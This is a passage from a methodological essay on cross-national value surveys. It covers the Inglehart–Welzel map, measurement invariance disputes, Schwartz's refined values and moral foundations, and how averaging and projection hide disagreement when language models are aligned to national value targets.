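where r is the correlation. With five items, the variance between countries falls from 0.20 to 0.136, but the variance within them falls from 0.80 to 0.256. The countries' share rises from 20 to 35 percent, although nobody has changed an answer.

Real maps seem to behave similarly. De Benedictis and colleagues' two axes keep 71 percent of the variance between countries, and Tao and colleagues' keep 39 percent of the variance among individuals. If both figures applied to the same axes, projection would multiply the countries' share of the variance by 0.71/0.39, about 1.8. A share of 20 percent, typical for a single item, would become 36 percent on an axis, which is within the range implied by the distances from Italy. The estimate is rough because the two maps are constructed differently, but it suggests that the two sides are mostly measuring different things. It also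 shows that projection discards disagreements among compatriots at a higher rate than disagreements between nations.

Disagreements inside countries are still large enough to matter on the map itself. If Tao and colleagues' component scores have a standard deviation of one before rescaling for the published chart, and if between a third and two-thirds of their variance lies within countries, then a typical respondent is 1.4 to 2.0 units from their own country's point. The American and Canadian points were only 0.38 apart. An evaluator who finds that a model is 0.3 units closer to Canada than to the United States has found a real difference in the model's distance from two averages, but it is small compared with the differences among Americans.

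### Averages of smaller groups

Inglehart and Welzel also argue for treating the nation as the main unit because graduates and non-graduates of the same country are usually close together on the map. If education mattered more than nationality, graduates from all countries would cluster together. Highly educated Americans have basic values closer to those of less educated Americans than to those of educated Europeans. Men and women of the same country are also close, as are urban and rural residents. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, Inglehart and Baker (2000) likewise found that members of different religions in one society differ much less than societies do.

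Taras and colleagues disagree with Inglehart and Welzel about occupation. In their data, seven occupational groups account for about half of the variance in acceptance of unequal power, far more than 32 countries and regions do. They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. For the values on the map, Inglehart and Welzel's evidence is stronger because it comes from national surveys of whole populations. Values about bosses and rules at work may well follow occupation more closely than values about God do.

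Neither result settles how much individuals differ, because both compare group averages. Men and women could have the same average on abortion while half of each group accepts it and half rejects it. Inglehart and Welzel find that education, sex and region are poor predictors of a person's values, but this doesn't mean that people in a country agree. They say themselves that individual Italians can fall anywhere on the map. A developer who replaces one national target with separate targets for men and women, or for graduates and non-graduates, may therefore recover only a small part of the disagreement inside a country.

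### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a relationship among group averages also holds among the individuals in those groups. Inglehart and Welzel trace the warning against it to a classic article by William Robinson, published some sixty years before their own.

Two values can rise together across national averages even when they move in opposite directions among people within each country. Suppose two people in each of two countries rate their happiness and their acceptance of homosexuality on ten-point scales. In country A, one person answers 2 for happiness and 4 for acceptance, and the other answers 4 and 2. In country B, the answers are 6 and 8, and 8 and 6. Both averages are 3 in A and 7 in B, so the happier country is also more accepting, but within each country the happier person is less accepting.

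Happiness and acceptance of homosexuality belong to the same axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map because their national averages rise together. That correlation is weak evidence about whether a happy Brazilian accepts homosexuality. The two axes describe individuals much less well than they describe countries, as the 39 and 71 percent figures show, so guessing one of a person's values from another is risky even when both are on the same axis. Hofstede responded to critics by stressing that his dimensions suit only comparisons between nations, yet researchers have continued to assign national scores to individuals.

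Inglehart and Welzel reply that some critics take Robinson's point too far. Robinson showed that the relationship between two variables can differ between individuals and groups, but this does not make group averages illegitimate. Economists calculate income per person and demographers calculate average fertility, and no one objects that individuals vary.

Inglehart and Welzel also show that national averages are reliable. For 22 societies, they compared two separate survey programmes, the WVS/EVS and the European Social Survey, on the share of people who never or practically never attend religious services. The results correlated at 0.97 and differed by an average of 3.5 percentage points, about the usual margin of sampling error. For a question on prayer, the correlation was 0.91. Averages this consistent can reasonably be treated as facts about a society, and Inglehart and Welzel use them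 to explain other societal facts, such as how democratic a country is.

This defence succeeds for explaining what happens to whole societies. They concede that averages "tell only part of the story" and that the spread and skew of opinion within a society are also informative, but after examining these they judge the differences between averages to be the most significant aspect "for present purposes". A language model mostly answers one person at a time, and the argument doesn't show that the average is the right quantity for that.

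### Different populations with the same average

A survey might ask people whether abortion is justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). In one country, everyone answers 5. In another, half the people answer 1 and half answer 9. Both countries average 5, so they get the same score on this item, even though the second is deeply divided over abortion and the first is unanimous.

A model that answers 5 matches everyone in the first country. In the second, where half the people answer 1 and half answer 9, it is four points away from everyone. If it answered 1 instead, it would match half the population exactly and be eight points away from the other half. Its average error would still be four points, but its average squared error would double from 16 to 32. Choosing the national average as a target therefore means preferring an answer that is moderately wrong for everyone to one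 that is right for some and badly wrong for others. That may be sensible for a public information leaflet, but it is a choice about how to treat disagreement, and the map doesn't show that people disagree.

Sampling many answers from a model doesn't show whether it reproduces a country's disagreements if the evaluator then averages them. If half the country answers 1 and half answers 9, a model that gives each answer half the time matches the country, but it gets the same score as a model that always answers 5. To tell the two models apart, the evaluator has to compare the whole distribution of answers.

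Strong views on different issues can also cancel out within one person. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, shows how this affects scales that place American voters between liberal and conservative. A voter with an extreme liberal view on one issue and an extreme conservative view on another lands in the middle and looks moderate. A legislator with mildly conservative views on both issues lands at the conservative end and looks extreme. Broockman concludes that these scales mainly measure how consistently someone takes one side.

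Broockman also shows how matching a score can lead a representative away from the public. In a simple version of the example, five voters each take the liberal side on three of five issues, and each issue has a liberal majority of three to two. A representative who follows the majority on each issue casts five liberal votes and looks more liberal than every constituent. To match the voters' score of three out of five, the representative would have to vote against the majority on any two issues. Tuning a model to a population's average score creates the same incentive to depart from majority opinion.

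To test whether real voters are like this, Broockman asked Americans about twelve issues on seven-point scales. Each point described a concrete policy. Points 3 and 5 were the typical Democratic and Republican positions, and points 1, 2, 6 and 7 were more extreme than the positions of nearly all members of Congress from either party. On a typical issue, about 45 percent of respondents chose one of these four points and 18 percent chose point 4, the middle. People with moderate overall scores were no less likely to choose extreme policies than people with extreme scores.

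Carelessness does not fully explain these answers. When 515 people answered again two months later, their answers to the same question correlated at 0.56, compared with 0.13 for answers to different questions. If the answers were just noisy signs of one underlying ideology, the two correlations should have been similar. But a correlation of 0.56 is still consistent with a good deal of error, and some extreme answers probably came from people who misread the scale or had no settled view.

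Fowler and colleagues defended the opposite position in 2023. Their statistical model sorts voters into three types: those whose answers follow a single left–right scale, those with genuine views that don't follow it, and those who answer at random. Roughly three-quarters of voters fell into the first group, and the researchers concluded that the many people near the middle of the scale really are centrists.

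Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) object in *Moderates* that the method favours this result. It lets voters who follow the scale take any position along a line, but it requires everyone with other genuine views to share a single pattern of opinion. A line passes close to more voters than a single point does, so the method counts many people as ideological only because the alternative fits them worse. In a simulation with two kinds of issue, the method correctly classed voters who were liberal on one kind and conservative on the other as non-ideological, but it classed most voters with the reverse combination as followers of the scale, and therefore as moderates.

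This criticism removes the main support for Fowler and colleagues' conclusion but doesn't prove that true centrists are rare. Broockman's survey provides more direct evidence on that question, because it offered people centrist policies and most chose something else. It covers American policy disputes rather than basic values, so the exact proportions may not carry over to the cultural map. Opposing answers still cancel out on that map, even with a second axis, because the cancelling results from adding up answers.

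### What a national target offers one person

Schwartz had spent a career comparing national cultures and had to reconcile that work with the findings made with Fischer. In 2014 Schwartz argued that a national culture is a latent system, which researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from its effects, and that individuals need not share it. On this view, the average of individual values indicates something outside any one person, much as average clothing indicates the climate even though people dress differently. Large disagreements within a country would therefore not be evidence against national culture.

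This argument defends the national average as a measure of culture, but it weakens the case for using it as an alignment target. If people need not share the culture they live in, a model that matches a country's culture need not match its users' values. Such a model might suit tasks addressed to the whole country, such as drafting a text that should not seem foreign to the public. But when someone asks for advice about leaving a religion or ending a pregnancy, the culture is part of their situation, and they may disagree with it.

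Based on the variance shares, knowing a user's nationality helps little in predicting their answers. If a model knows nothing about a person, its best guess at their answer to a survey question is the world average. If it learns the person's country and guesses the national average instead, its average squared error falls by exactly the countries' share of the variance. When that share is 20 percent, the typical size of the error falls to √0.8, or 89 percent, of its original value. For questions about sexuality, where the share averages 31 percent, it falls to 83 percent.

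## Whether an axis means the same thing in every country

A national average can be accurate without being comparable to another country's. The Inglehart–Welzel map scores every country's answers with the same formula, which makes sense only if the same answers indicate the same values everywhere. Survey methodologists call this condition measurement invariance, which requires the survey items to relate to an axis in the same way in every group compared. Political scientists have argued since 2016 about whether Inglehart and Welzel's measures meet this condition and whether they need to.

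### Same items, same loadings, same baselines

Most tests of invariance use the factor model with a baseline added:

answer = baseline + loading × underlying value + error.

The baseline is the typical answer of someone whose underlying value is zero. Researchers usually check three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

- Configural invariance requires the same items to load on the axis in every country. Without it, two countries' scores add up different things.
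- Metric invariance also requires the loadings to be equal, so that a given rise in the underlying value moves the answer equally far everywhere. Researchers can then compare how strongly the value is related to other things, but not its average level.
- Scalar invariance requires equal baselines as well. Only then can researchers compare national averages, which is what a value map does.

Suppose people in countries P and Q have the same underlying value, 2, and answer a question about divorce on a scale from 1 to 10. In P the baseline is 3 and the loading is 1, so the average answer is 5 (3 + 1 × 2). In Q the loading is the same but the baseline is 4, perhaps because the translator chose a milder word for "justifiable", so the average answer is 6, one point higher despite the identical values. If Q instead has the same baseline as P but a loading of 0.5, its average is 4. If the underlying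 value then rises from 2 to 4 in both countries, P's average rises to 7 and Q's to 5, so the gap doubles from one point to two.

Answering habits can have the same effect. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, describes two countries whose people favour something equally and should average about 3.5 on a four-point scale. If people in one country prefer the ends of the scale and people in the other avoid them, the first country's average moves toward 4 and the second's toward 3. Interviewing more people doesn't remove this error, because everyone in a country shares it. Sokolov adds that real differences in answering style are often small.

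### Tests of the map and its successor

José Alemán and Dwayne Woods started the dispute in 2016. According to Sokolov, they used all World Values Survey data from 1981 to 2014 to test both axes of the map and Welzel's later indices of secular and emancipative values. They fitted the same factor model to several groups of countries, called cultural zones, and checked whether the loadings matched. They concluded that the measures were mostly not comparable, "except among a small number of Western post-industrial societies". *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of language models and European survey respondents, repeats this warning and cites better results for a questionnaire based on Schwartz's values.

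Alemán and Woods's evidence on emancipative values was limited. They reported results for only four of Welzel's ten zones, and three of those contained just one country each. They also left out one item and used two of the index's four parts. Sokolov therefore repeated the test with all ten zones and all twelve items.

The index of emancipative values measures how much freedom people claim for themselves and grant to others. It averages four parts, each made of three items:

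| Part | What counts toward a high score |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Wanting children to learn independence and imagination, but not obedience |
| Choice | Accepting divorce, abortion and homosexuality |
| Equality | Denying that men make better political leaders, that they should come first when jobs are scarce, and that education matters more for boys |
| Voice | Giving priority to free speech, to people's say in government, and to their say at work and in their communities |

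The map also uses several of these items but groups them differently. It puts abortion and homosexuality on separate axes, while Welzel's index puts them in the same part.

In data from 2010–2014, the index failed even the test of configural invariance. Every zone had at least one loading below 0.30, a common minimum for a meaningful link. Free speech had a loading of 0.58 in Welzel's New West zone and −0.33 in sub-Saharan Africa. Sokolov had to drop the item in five other zones to estimate the model. The New West, a group of rich countries, also had a negative loading of −0.39 for wanting more say in government.

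The question format explains some of this. Respondents rank goals, so someone who puts free speech first can't also put a say in government first. Ordinary factor analysis doesn't suit rankings. But Sokolov cites a study by Ippel, Gelissen and Moors that used a method designed for rankings and still found that the map's postmaterialist index was not invariant across ten Western European countries.

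Choice did much better, with all three items loading at least 0.46 in every zone. It still failed the strict tests. A standard index of fit, for which 1 is perfect, fell to 0.91 when Sokolov forced the loadings to be equal across zones, and to 0.56 when the baselines had to be equal too. A fall of more than 0.01 usually counts against invariance. Sokolov then used an approximate Bayesian test, which allows small differences in loadings and baselines. Choice passed across the ten zones and, with some exceptions, across countries.

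The exceptions were all Muslim-majority countries. Sokolov suggests that attitudes to homosexuality separate from attitudes to abortion and divorce there because Islamic law criminalizes homosexual acts but allows abortion and divorce in some circumstances. In Pakistan, however, the estimated loading for homosexuality was 0.01 in the 1999–2004 wave and 1.13 in the 2010–2014 wave, when the average for all countries was 0.75. Religious law alone is unlikely to explain such a jump, so translation, sampling or fieldwork probably played a part. Sokolov's later guide, *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, reports simulations suggesting that accurate rankings need a smaller tolerance than the one used for most of the country tests. Choice is the most comparable part of the index, but it is only approximately comparable.

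Sokolov also objects that the index mixes different values. For instance, choice and equality together account for nearly all of its link with democracy, so the total hides which values matter. Sokolov simulated three positively correlated traits, one with a strong positive effect on an outcome, one with a moderate positive effect and one with a moderate negative effect. The sum of all the items correlated with the outcome at about 0.45. A researcher would probably have taken this as support for the index, and would have missed that one trait lowered the outcome.

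### An index that reflects a cause and an index that is a sum

In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, Welzel and Inglehart replied to Alemán and Woods that critics were applying the wrong standard. Their argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of index.

Methodologists call an index reflective when its parts are treated as signs of one underlying cause, as fever, chills and aching muscles can be signs of one infection. The parts are then expected to occur together, and a doctor would doubt the diagnosis if they didn't. An index is formative when its parts define it, as a household's wealth is the sum of its house, savings and pension. These parts don't have to correlate, so it makes sense to add them up even though people with large savings often rent.

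Welzel and Inglehart class their value indices as formative. If they are right, unequal loadings are weak evidence about whether an index is valid. Welzel (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, calls the underlying principle "compositional substitutability". Very different mixes of answers can produce similar totals, and if those totals lead to the same outcomes, one mix can substitute for another. Welzel would therefore judge an index by what it predicts. According to Sokolov, Welzel and Inglehart say their indices explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in dozens of indicators of development, cultural history and institutional performance across about 100 countries.

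Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, asks how wanting independent children could make up for a lack of tolerance. On an index from 0 to 1 combining the two, a score of 0.5 might mean tolerance alone, a wish for independent children alone, or a moderate amount of both. Rudnev also calls the approach authoritarian, because researchers declare that a concept exists and then apply it to countries where the data don't support it. Welzel replies that if this objection held, medicine would have to stop defining health.

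That answer defends researchers' right to set a standard, but it turns a country's score into a measure of distance from an ideal that Welzel chose, whether or not people there think in those terms. Sokolov calls this normative measurement and grants that it can be useful. Welzel and Inglehart themselves say that whether a society wishes to be judged by this standard is a different question, but it is the main one for a developer who wants a model to match what a population values.

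Sokolov doubts that the index is formative. If the next survey dropped every question about one part, such as voice, researchers would probably estimate the missing scores from the other three parts and keep using the index, given how they use it now. That works only if the parts reflect something they share. In a formative index such as household wealth, you can't estimate a household's savings from its house in this way. Welzel had also used factor analysis to support the index, and that method assumes the parts have a shared cause.

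Sokolov accepts the formative argument for an index of authoritarian misunderstandings of democracy. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* treats the belief that the army should take over from an incompetent government and the belief that religious authorities should interpret the laws as separate mistakes. Someone can make either mistake without the other, and someone who makes both misunderstands democracy more. Researchers therefore have to justify calling an index formative case by case, based on its particular parts.

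### How closed scales weaken correlations

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, attribute much of the apparent failure of invariance to the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. Welzel explains in *Measurement Equivalence?* that as a country's averages approach the end of a scale, the upper limit on the correlations between its items falls.

Suppose, for example, that people in two countries answer yes-or-no questions about whether they accept abortion and divorce, and that in both countries everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce. In one, 60 percent accept divorce and 45 percent accept abortion, and the two answers correlate at 0.74. In the other, the figures are 20 and 5 percent, and the correlation is 0.46. The items look much less coherent in the second country, although the same rule connects the two views in both. A researcher would be wrong to conclude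 that people there understood the questions differently.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that factor analysts have methods for this kind of answer. These methods treat a "yes" as a sign that a person has passed a threshold on a continuous scale, and estimate the correlation on that scale. In the example, the estimated correlation would be near-perfect in both countries.

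In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) offer a mathematical proof that differences in group averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. They direct it especially at the mainstream version of the test, so the two sides are partly discussing different methods. Sokolov's results suggest that the arithmetic isn't the only problem, because the index still failed with an estimator designed for ordered categories, which suited nine of the twelve items. The limits of a scale can weaken a positive correlation but can't make it negative, so they don't explain the loading of −0.33 for free speech in sub-Saharan Africa, though the ranking format might.

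### Whether outside links can replace the tests

Welzel's remaining argument is that an index that correlates strongly with other facts about countries must be measuring something real. Meuleman and colleagues object that this test assumes the index is already comparable across countries. If people in richer countries tended to choose higher numbers on the scales whatever they thought, the index would rise with national income even if values were the same everywhere. The correlation would then wrongly appear to confirm that the index captures differences in values.

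In *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) agree with Welzel that invariance tests can mislead when the data violate the tests' assumptions. But they argue that scores can show the expected correlations and still be systematically biased, even in the most comparable part of the index. Their evidence comes from simulations, earlier research on intelligence and answering styles, and World Values Survey data on choice.

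The size of this bias matters more than whether it exists. Welzel and Inglehart had noted that choice and voice correlate at 0.22 among individuals and 0.62 among countries, and attributed the difference to averaging, which removes individual errors. Sokolov shows that errors shared by a whole country could produce a similar increase. In a simulation with 100 countries of 1,000 people each, adding such errors raised the correlation between national averages to 0.55, more than twice the correlation among individuals. But Sokolov assigned people to these countries at random, so the countries' true values differed only by chance, far less than those of real countries, and even small shared errors could outweigh the true differences.

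A direct estimate for choice is milder. Among 58 countries, its correlation with people's willingness to fight for their country is −0.50 using raw scores and −0.44 after adjusting for measurement error. Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures in Cross-National Surveys*, also notes that errors unrelated to either the true values or the outcome usually weaken a correlation, so the strong links Welzel cites are real evidence. They are weaker evidence when the errors could be correlated with the outcome, as in the example of rich countries.

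The full index fails the standard tests. Welzel and Inglehart themselves reported that its items correlate weakly and unevenly within countries. Failing these tests doesn't prove that people understand the questions differently, but national averages can be biased even when they correlate strongly with outside measures. The two sides still disagree about how much of the failure comes from closed scales and whether the index is formative. Nobody has a good estimate of the bias in autonomy, equality and voice, because the adjustment Sokolov used for choice requires at least configural invariance.

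### Equal scores from different commitments

The items might also work differently for language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a test by Dorner and colleagues, who gave three models a standard personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites, and their answers lacked the five-factor structure found in people. Some scales still had good internal consistency, so an evaluator who checked only that would have missed the problem. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered 45 human questionnaires, and a single component accounted for 47 percent of the variance between models. Neither study tests the cultural map, but both give reason to doubt that weights estimated from people suit models.

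Treating the index as formative avoids the need for equal loadings, but it makes equal scores harder to interpret. The table shows item scores, from 0 to 1, for an imaginary target population and three models. Homosexuality, autonomy and equality are fixed at 0.5 for all of them. Choice is the average of abortion, divorce and homosexuality, and the index is the average of its four parts.

| | Abortion | Divorce | Choice | Voice | Index |
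|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model X | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Model Y | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Model Z | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three models match the target's score exactly. On the survey's ten-point scale, model X rates abortion and divorce at about 8, while model Y rates them at about 3 and makes up the difference in the score by giving more weight to political voice. If the models act on these answers, a user considering leaving a marriage will get more sympathy from X, and a user who wants residents to have a say in a planning decision will get more support from Y.

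Welzel's criterion counts against treating these models as equivalent. Under it, different mixes are interchangeable only when they lead to the same outcomes, and Welzel's evidence that they do concerns outcomes of whole countries, such as economic development. The relevant outcomes for a model are its responses to users, so an evaluator would have to show that models with equal scores respond alike.

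Choice is the part of the index that is most comparable across countries. Using only choice would show that X and Y differ from the target, but it would miss Z, which matches the target on both choice and the full index even though it accepts abortion and rejects divorce.

The two-axis map limits some of these substitutions. Abortion is on one axis and the postmaterialist index, which covers political voice, is on the other, so answers on one can do little to offset answers on the other. But answers on the same axis can still cancel each other out, and the map has no item on divorce.

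## What Schwartz's values and the moral foundations merge

Adding axes can keep more disagreements visible, and psychologists have done this with two widely used questionnaires. Schwartz began with ten values and now distinguishes nineteen. Moral foundations researchers began with five foundations and later added a sixth by splitting fairness in two. Each split separated convictions that the earlier version had added together, so the revisions show what a merged axis loses. The drawback of splitting is that some of the narrower scales are unreliable.

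### From nineteen values to two axes

Schwartz arranges values in a circle, where neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. The circle has no natural boundaries, so it can be divided into many narrow values or a few broad ones. *A Hierarchical Structure of Basic Human Values* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014), which Schwartz co-wrote, calls the possible ways of dividing it "somewhat arbitrary".

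The table groups nineteen narrow values into four broad ones, as Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) did for their large cross-cultural test.

| Broad value | Basic values | Narrow values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | Concern for equality and justice; care for nature; tolerance; caring for one's own group; being dependable; humility |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Security of society; personal security; following rules; not upsetting people; tradition; face (protecting one's public image) |
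| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Freedom of thought; freedom of action; stimulation; hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Achievement; power over people; power over resources |

Six narrow values averaged into one can still change in five independent ways without changing the average. The four broad values average six, six, four and three narrow values, so their scores leave out 5 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 15 independent directions of disagreement. The usual two-axis summary, which sets openness against conservation and self-transcendence against self-enhancement, leaves out 17.

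Some values, such as hedonism, lie between two broader categories, and researchers have to decide how to count them. Schwartz and Cieciuch count hedonism toward openness because it correlates more strongly with openness than with self-enhancement in most groups, but an earlier study by Cieciuch and Davidov counted it toward both. The same answers from a person who values pleasure highly can therefore produce different self-enhancement scores, depending on the method.

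Reducing the four broad values to two axes merges opposites rather than neighbours. A position between openness and conservation is the difference between two scores, so someone who rates both at 5 has the same position as someone who rates both at 2. Little is lost when opposite values have a strong negative correlation. In the nine-country sample that Cieciuch and colleagues studied, however, the correlation was negative but small even for self-transcendence and self-enhancement, the strongest opposition on the circle. For two standardised scores with correlation r, the difference between them accounts for (1 − r)/2 of their combined variance. If r is −0.2, the axis keeps 60 percent of that variance and discards 40 percent.

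### Subtracting each person's average

The current version of Schwartz's questionnaire has 57 one-sentence portraits of people, such as "Obeying all the laws is important to her". Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Three portraits measure each narrow value. Most people like to think they care about values, so four of the six answers express different degrees of similarity.

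Some respondents rate nearly everything high, and others rate nearly everything low. To correct for this, Schwartz recommends centring. *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21* (Cieciuch and Davidov, 2012) describes this as subtracting a person's average over all items from each answer. Suppose one person rates three values 6, 5 and 4, and another rates them 4, 3 and 2. After centring, both have scores of 1, 0 and −1.

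Schwartz wants to measure priorities, and these two people have the same priorities. But the second person may really care less about all three values, and centring removes that difference along with any habit of choosing low numbers. Centring is itself a projection that discards the direction in which all the answers rise or fall together, before any values are merged.

Centring also makes values look more opposed than they are. Centred scores must add up to zero, so when one rises, others must fall. If n scores vary equally, their average correlation after centring is exactly −1/(n − 1). For four scores centred on their own average, that is −0.33, even if people's commitments to the four values are unrelated. But centring doesn't determine *which* values are most opposed, so it can't explain their order around the circle.

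The discarded direction may matter a good deal for a language model. In Dorner and colleagues' personality test, models tended to agree with statements and also with their opposites. If a model did this on Schwartz's questionnaire, its centred scores would look ordinary and would not show that it had endorsed almost every portrait.

### How well the narrow values hold up

Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the 57-item questionnaire on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, in 32 languages. They used Cronbach's alpha to measure how consistently people answered the three items for each value. For 15 of the 19 values, alpha exceeded 0.60 in at least 41 groups. The threshold is lenient because each value has only three items. The other four values met it in fewer groups: freedom of thought in 35, achievement in 27, personal security in 16 and humility in 4.

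The broad values were much more reliable. All four had an alpha above 0.70 in every group, and they averaged 0.84, compared with 0.70 for the narrow values. This is weaker evidence for merging than it looks, because the broad values also have between nine and eighteen items each. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an alpha of 0.70 from three items implies that the items correlate at about 0.44. An alpha of 0.84 from fourteen items, roughly the average number, implies a correlation of only 0.27. The broad scores are more reliable because they average more answers, even though those answers have less in common.

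Writing more items would raise reliability nearly as much as merging values does. If each narrow value had six items as good as the present three, its alpha would rise to about 0.82. The resulting 114-item questionnaire would tire most people, which is a good reason to merge values when surveying them but a poor one when the respondent is a language model.

Schwartz and Cieciuch also tested whether people treat the narrow values as distinct. A model with six separate self-transcendence values fitted well in nearly every group. For self-enhancement, the model that separated achievement from the two kinds of power met all the standards of fit without adjustments in only 22 of the 49 groups. It fitted worse in less developed countries, with a correlation of 0.55 between human development and one index of fit. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that where resources are scarce, people may have less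 reason to distinguish one form of self-interest from another, which would mean that no single number of axes suits every population.

Comparing averages across countries is harder. The loadings were similar enough across the 49 groups for three of the four broad values, and nearly so for self-enhancement after an adjustment. The baselines were not similar enough for any of the four, so Schwartz and Cieciuch warn against comparing the groups' averages. An earlier version of the questionnaire had done better in a smaller test. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) reports that ten of the nineteen values had equal baselines in eight countries, and that all nineteen passed when small differences were allowed. The countries were Israel, New Zealand and six in Europe, so the test may have been easy to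 pass.

This warning also applies to studies of models. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* compared four early chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, with the published results from the 49 groups. If the averages for Ghana and Germany aren't comparable with each other, a model's distance from either is hard to interpret.

The published averages suggest how much detail the broad values lose. In the typical group, the centred score is 0.32 for the security of society and 0.28 for personal security, so people rate both above their own average. Tradition scores −0.72. All three belong to conservation, whose six narrow values average about −0.08. A model that swapped the scores for tradition and the security of society would match this average exactly, even though it reversed those two priorities. Averaging also hides a difference within universalism, where concern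 for equality and justice scores 0.50 and care for nature scores −0.11.

### Distinctions that first appeared as errors

Cieciuch and Davidov gave the older 40-item questionnaire, which measures ten values, to 602 Polish and 602 German students and tested which averages could be compared between the two countries. They accepted a value as comparable if at least two of its items had equal loadings and baselines in both countries. All the values except stimulation passed. When they repeated the analysis with the 21 items closest to those in the European Social Survey, benevolence and hedonism failed too. Cieciuch and Davidov did not find this surprising, because a value with more items has more chances to include two that match.

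Cieciuch and Davidov merged conformity and tradition into one factor because the two were too closely related in these samples for the model to separate. The nine comparable values therefore gave eight averages.

They also had to let the errors of certain items correlate to make the ten-value model fit. Correlated errors mean that people's answers to two items agree more than the value behind them can explain. Most of these pairs correspond to one of the new narrow values in Schwartz's revised theory, which came out the same year.

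| Items that agreed more than the ten-value model could explain | Narrow value in the revised theory |
|---|---|
| Caring for nature; adapting to nature | Care for nature |
| The country's security; social order and a stable government | Security of society |
| Behaving properly; being polite | Not upsetting people |
| Making one's own decisions; being independent | Freedom of action |

Cieciuch and Davidov also dropped two tradition items, about modesty and not asking for more than one has, because they seemed to measure humility, which later became a separate value. One other pair of items with correlated errors, about being ambitious and being better than others, did not become a new value, so correlated errors aren't always a sign of something important. But in four of the five cases, the part of the answers counted as error in one model became a value in the next.

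The narrower values also seem to matter outside the questionnaire. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Demirutku and colleagues tested the nineteen values on 6,059 people from ten countries and found that each had its own pattern of correlations with outside variables. *Applying the Refined Values Theory to Past Data* (2013) recovered several of them from old 40-item data and found that they can improve predictions. The distinct correlations are better evidence than the improved predictions, because two values that meant the same thing to people would not correlate differently with outside variables. Improved predictions are weaker evidence because adding predictors never makes a statistical model fit the same data worse.

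A pair of imaginary people shows what is at stake. They give identical answers to everything except two parts of universalism.

| | Care for nature | Concern for equality and justice | Tolerance | Universalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4.33 |
| Person B | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4.33 |

Centring doesn't separate A and B, because their overall averages are equal. They also match on self-transcendence and on both axes of the circle. If there were a plan to build housing for refugees on a meadow in their town, A would probably object and B would probably agree. A developer who aligned a model to their shared universalism score could not tell whether its answer would match A's or B's.

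### One rating, several meanings

Even nineteen values still merge different commitments, because the portraits are abstract. Schwartz defines tradition as maintaining "cultural, family, or religious traditions". Of three people who say that tradition matters greatly to them, one may mean a weekly church service, another an annual village festival, and the third the expectation that adult children live near their parents. Tolerance, or accepting people who are different from oneself, is likewise a different commitment in a mostly Muslim town, a mostly Catholic one and a mostly secular one.

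Tests of measurement invariance check whether items relate to a value in the same way in every group. They would often miss differences in what respondents have in mind, because they only compare the ratings with one another. If people in one country think of church whenever they read about tradition, and people in another think of festivals, the tradition items may correlate equally well in both countries. The loadings would then match even though the respondents were rating different customs.

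This abstraction is deliberate. Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations, and a questionnaire about church attendance would be useless for comparing Poland with Japan. A psychologist who wants to know whether people who prize tradition also prize security doesn't need to know which customs they follow. But a model that gives advice has to be specific. A developer can learn from a population's rating of tradition that the model should give weight to custom, but not which customs matter to that population.

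### How many moral foundations there are

The moral foundations questionnaires have also gone from fewer axes to more. Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek published the first version in 2011. Researchers often group two of its five foundations, care and fairness, as "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and the other three, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity), as "binding" because they hold groups together. This grouping reduces morality to two axes, which much of the early research used to describe American politics, with liberals giving priority to the individualizing foundations and conservatives giving the binding ones more weight than liberals do.

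Support for the five foundations came mainly from Western samples. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of psychological tests, finds little evidence that the structure holds elsewhere. When Iurino and Saucier fitted the five-factor model to data from 27 countries, it failed to converge, meaning the software never reached a stable set of loadings. A comparison of Iran and the United States did not find measurement invariance.

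A failure to converge is harder to interpret than a poor fit. It can happen because people's moral views have a different structure from the model's, because two factors are almost identical, or because the sample is too small for the model. The result is a good reason not to assume that the five scores are comparable across countries, but it doesn't establish what the right structure is.

Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, looked for a better model, using the same questionnaire with 11,496 people in five studies. None of the earlier models fitted their first sample adequately. Their own model has seven foundations. It keeps care and fairness unchanged, splits loyalty into loyalty to one's clan and loyalty to one's country, and separates purity from sanctity. Authority loses one item to sanctity and another to loyalty to country, which narrows it to respect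 for hierarchy.

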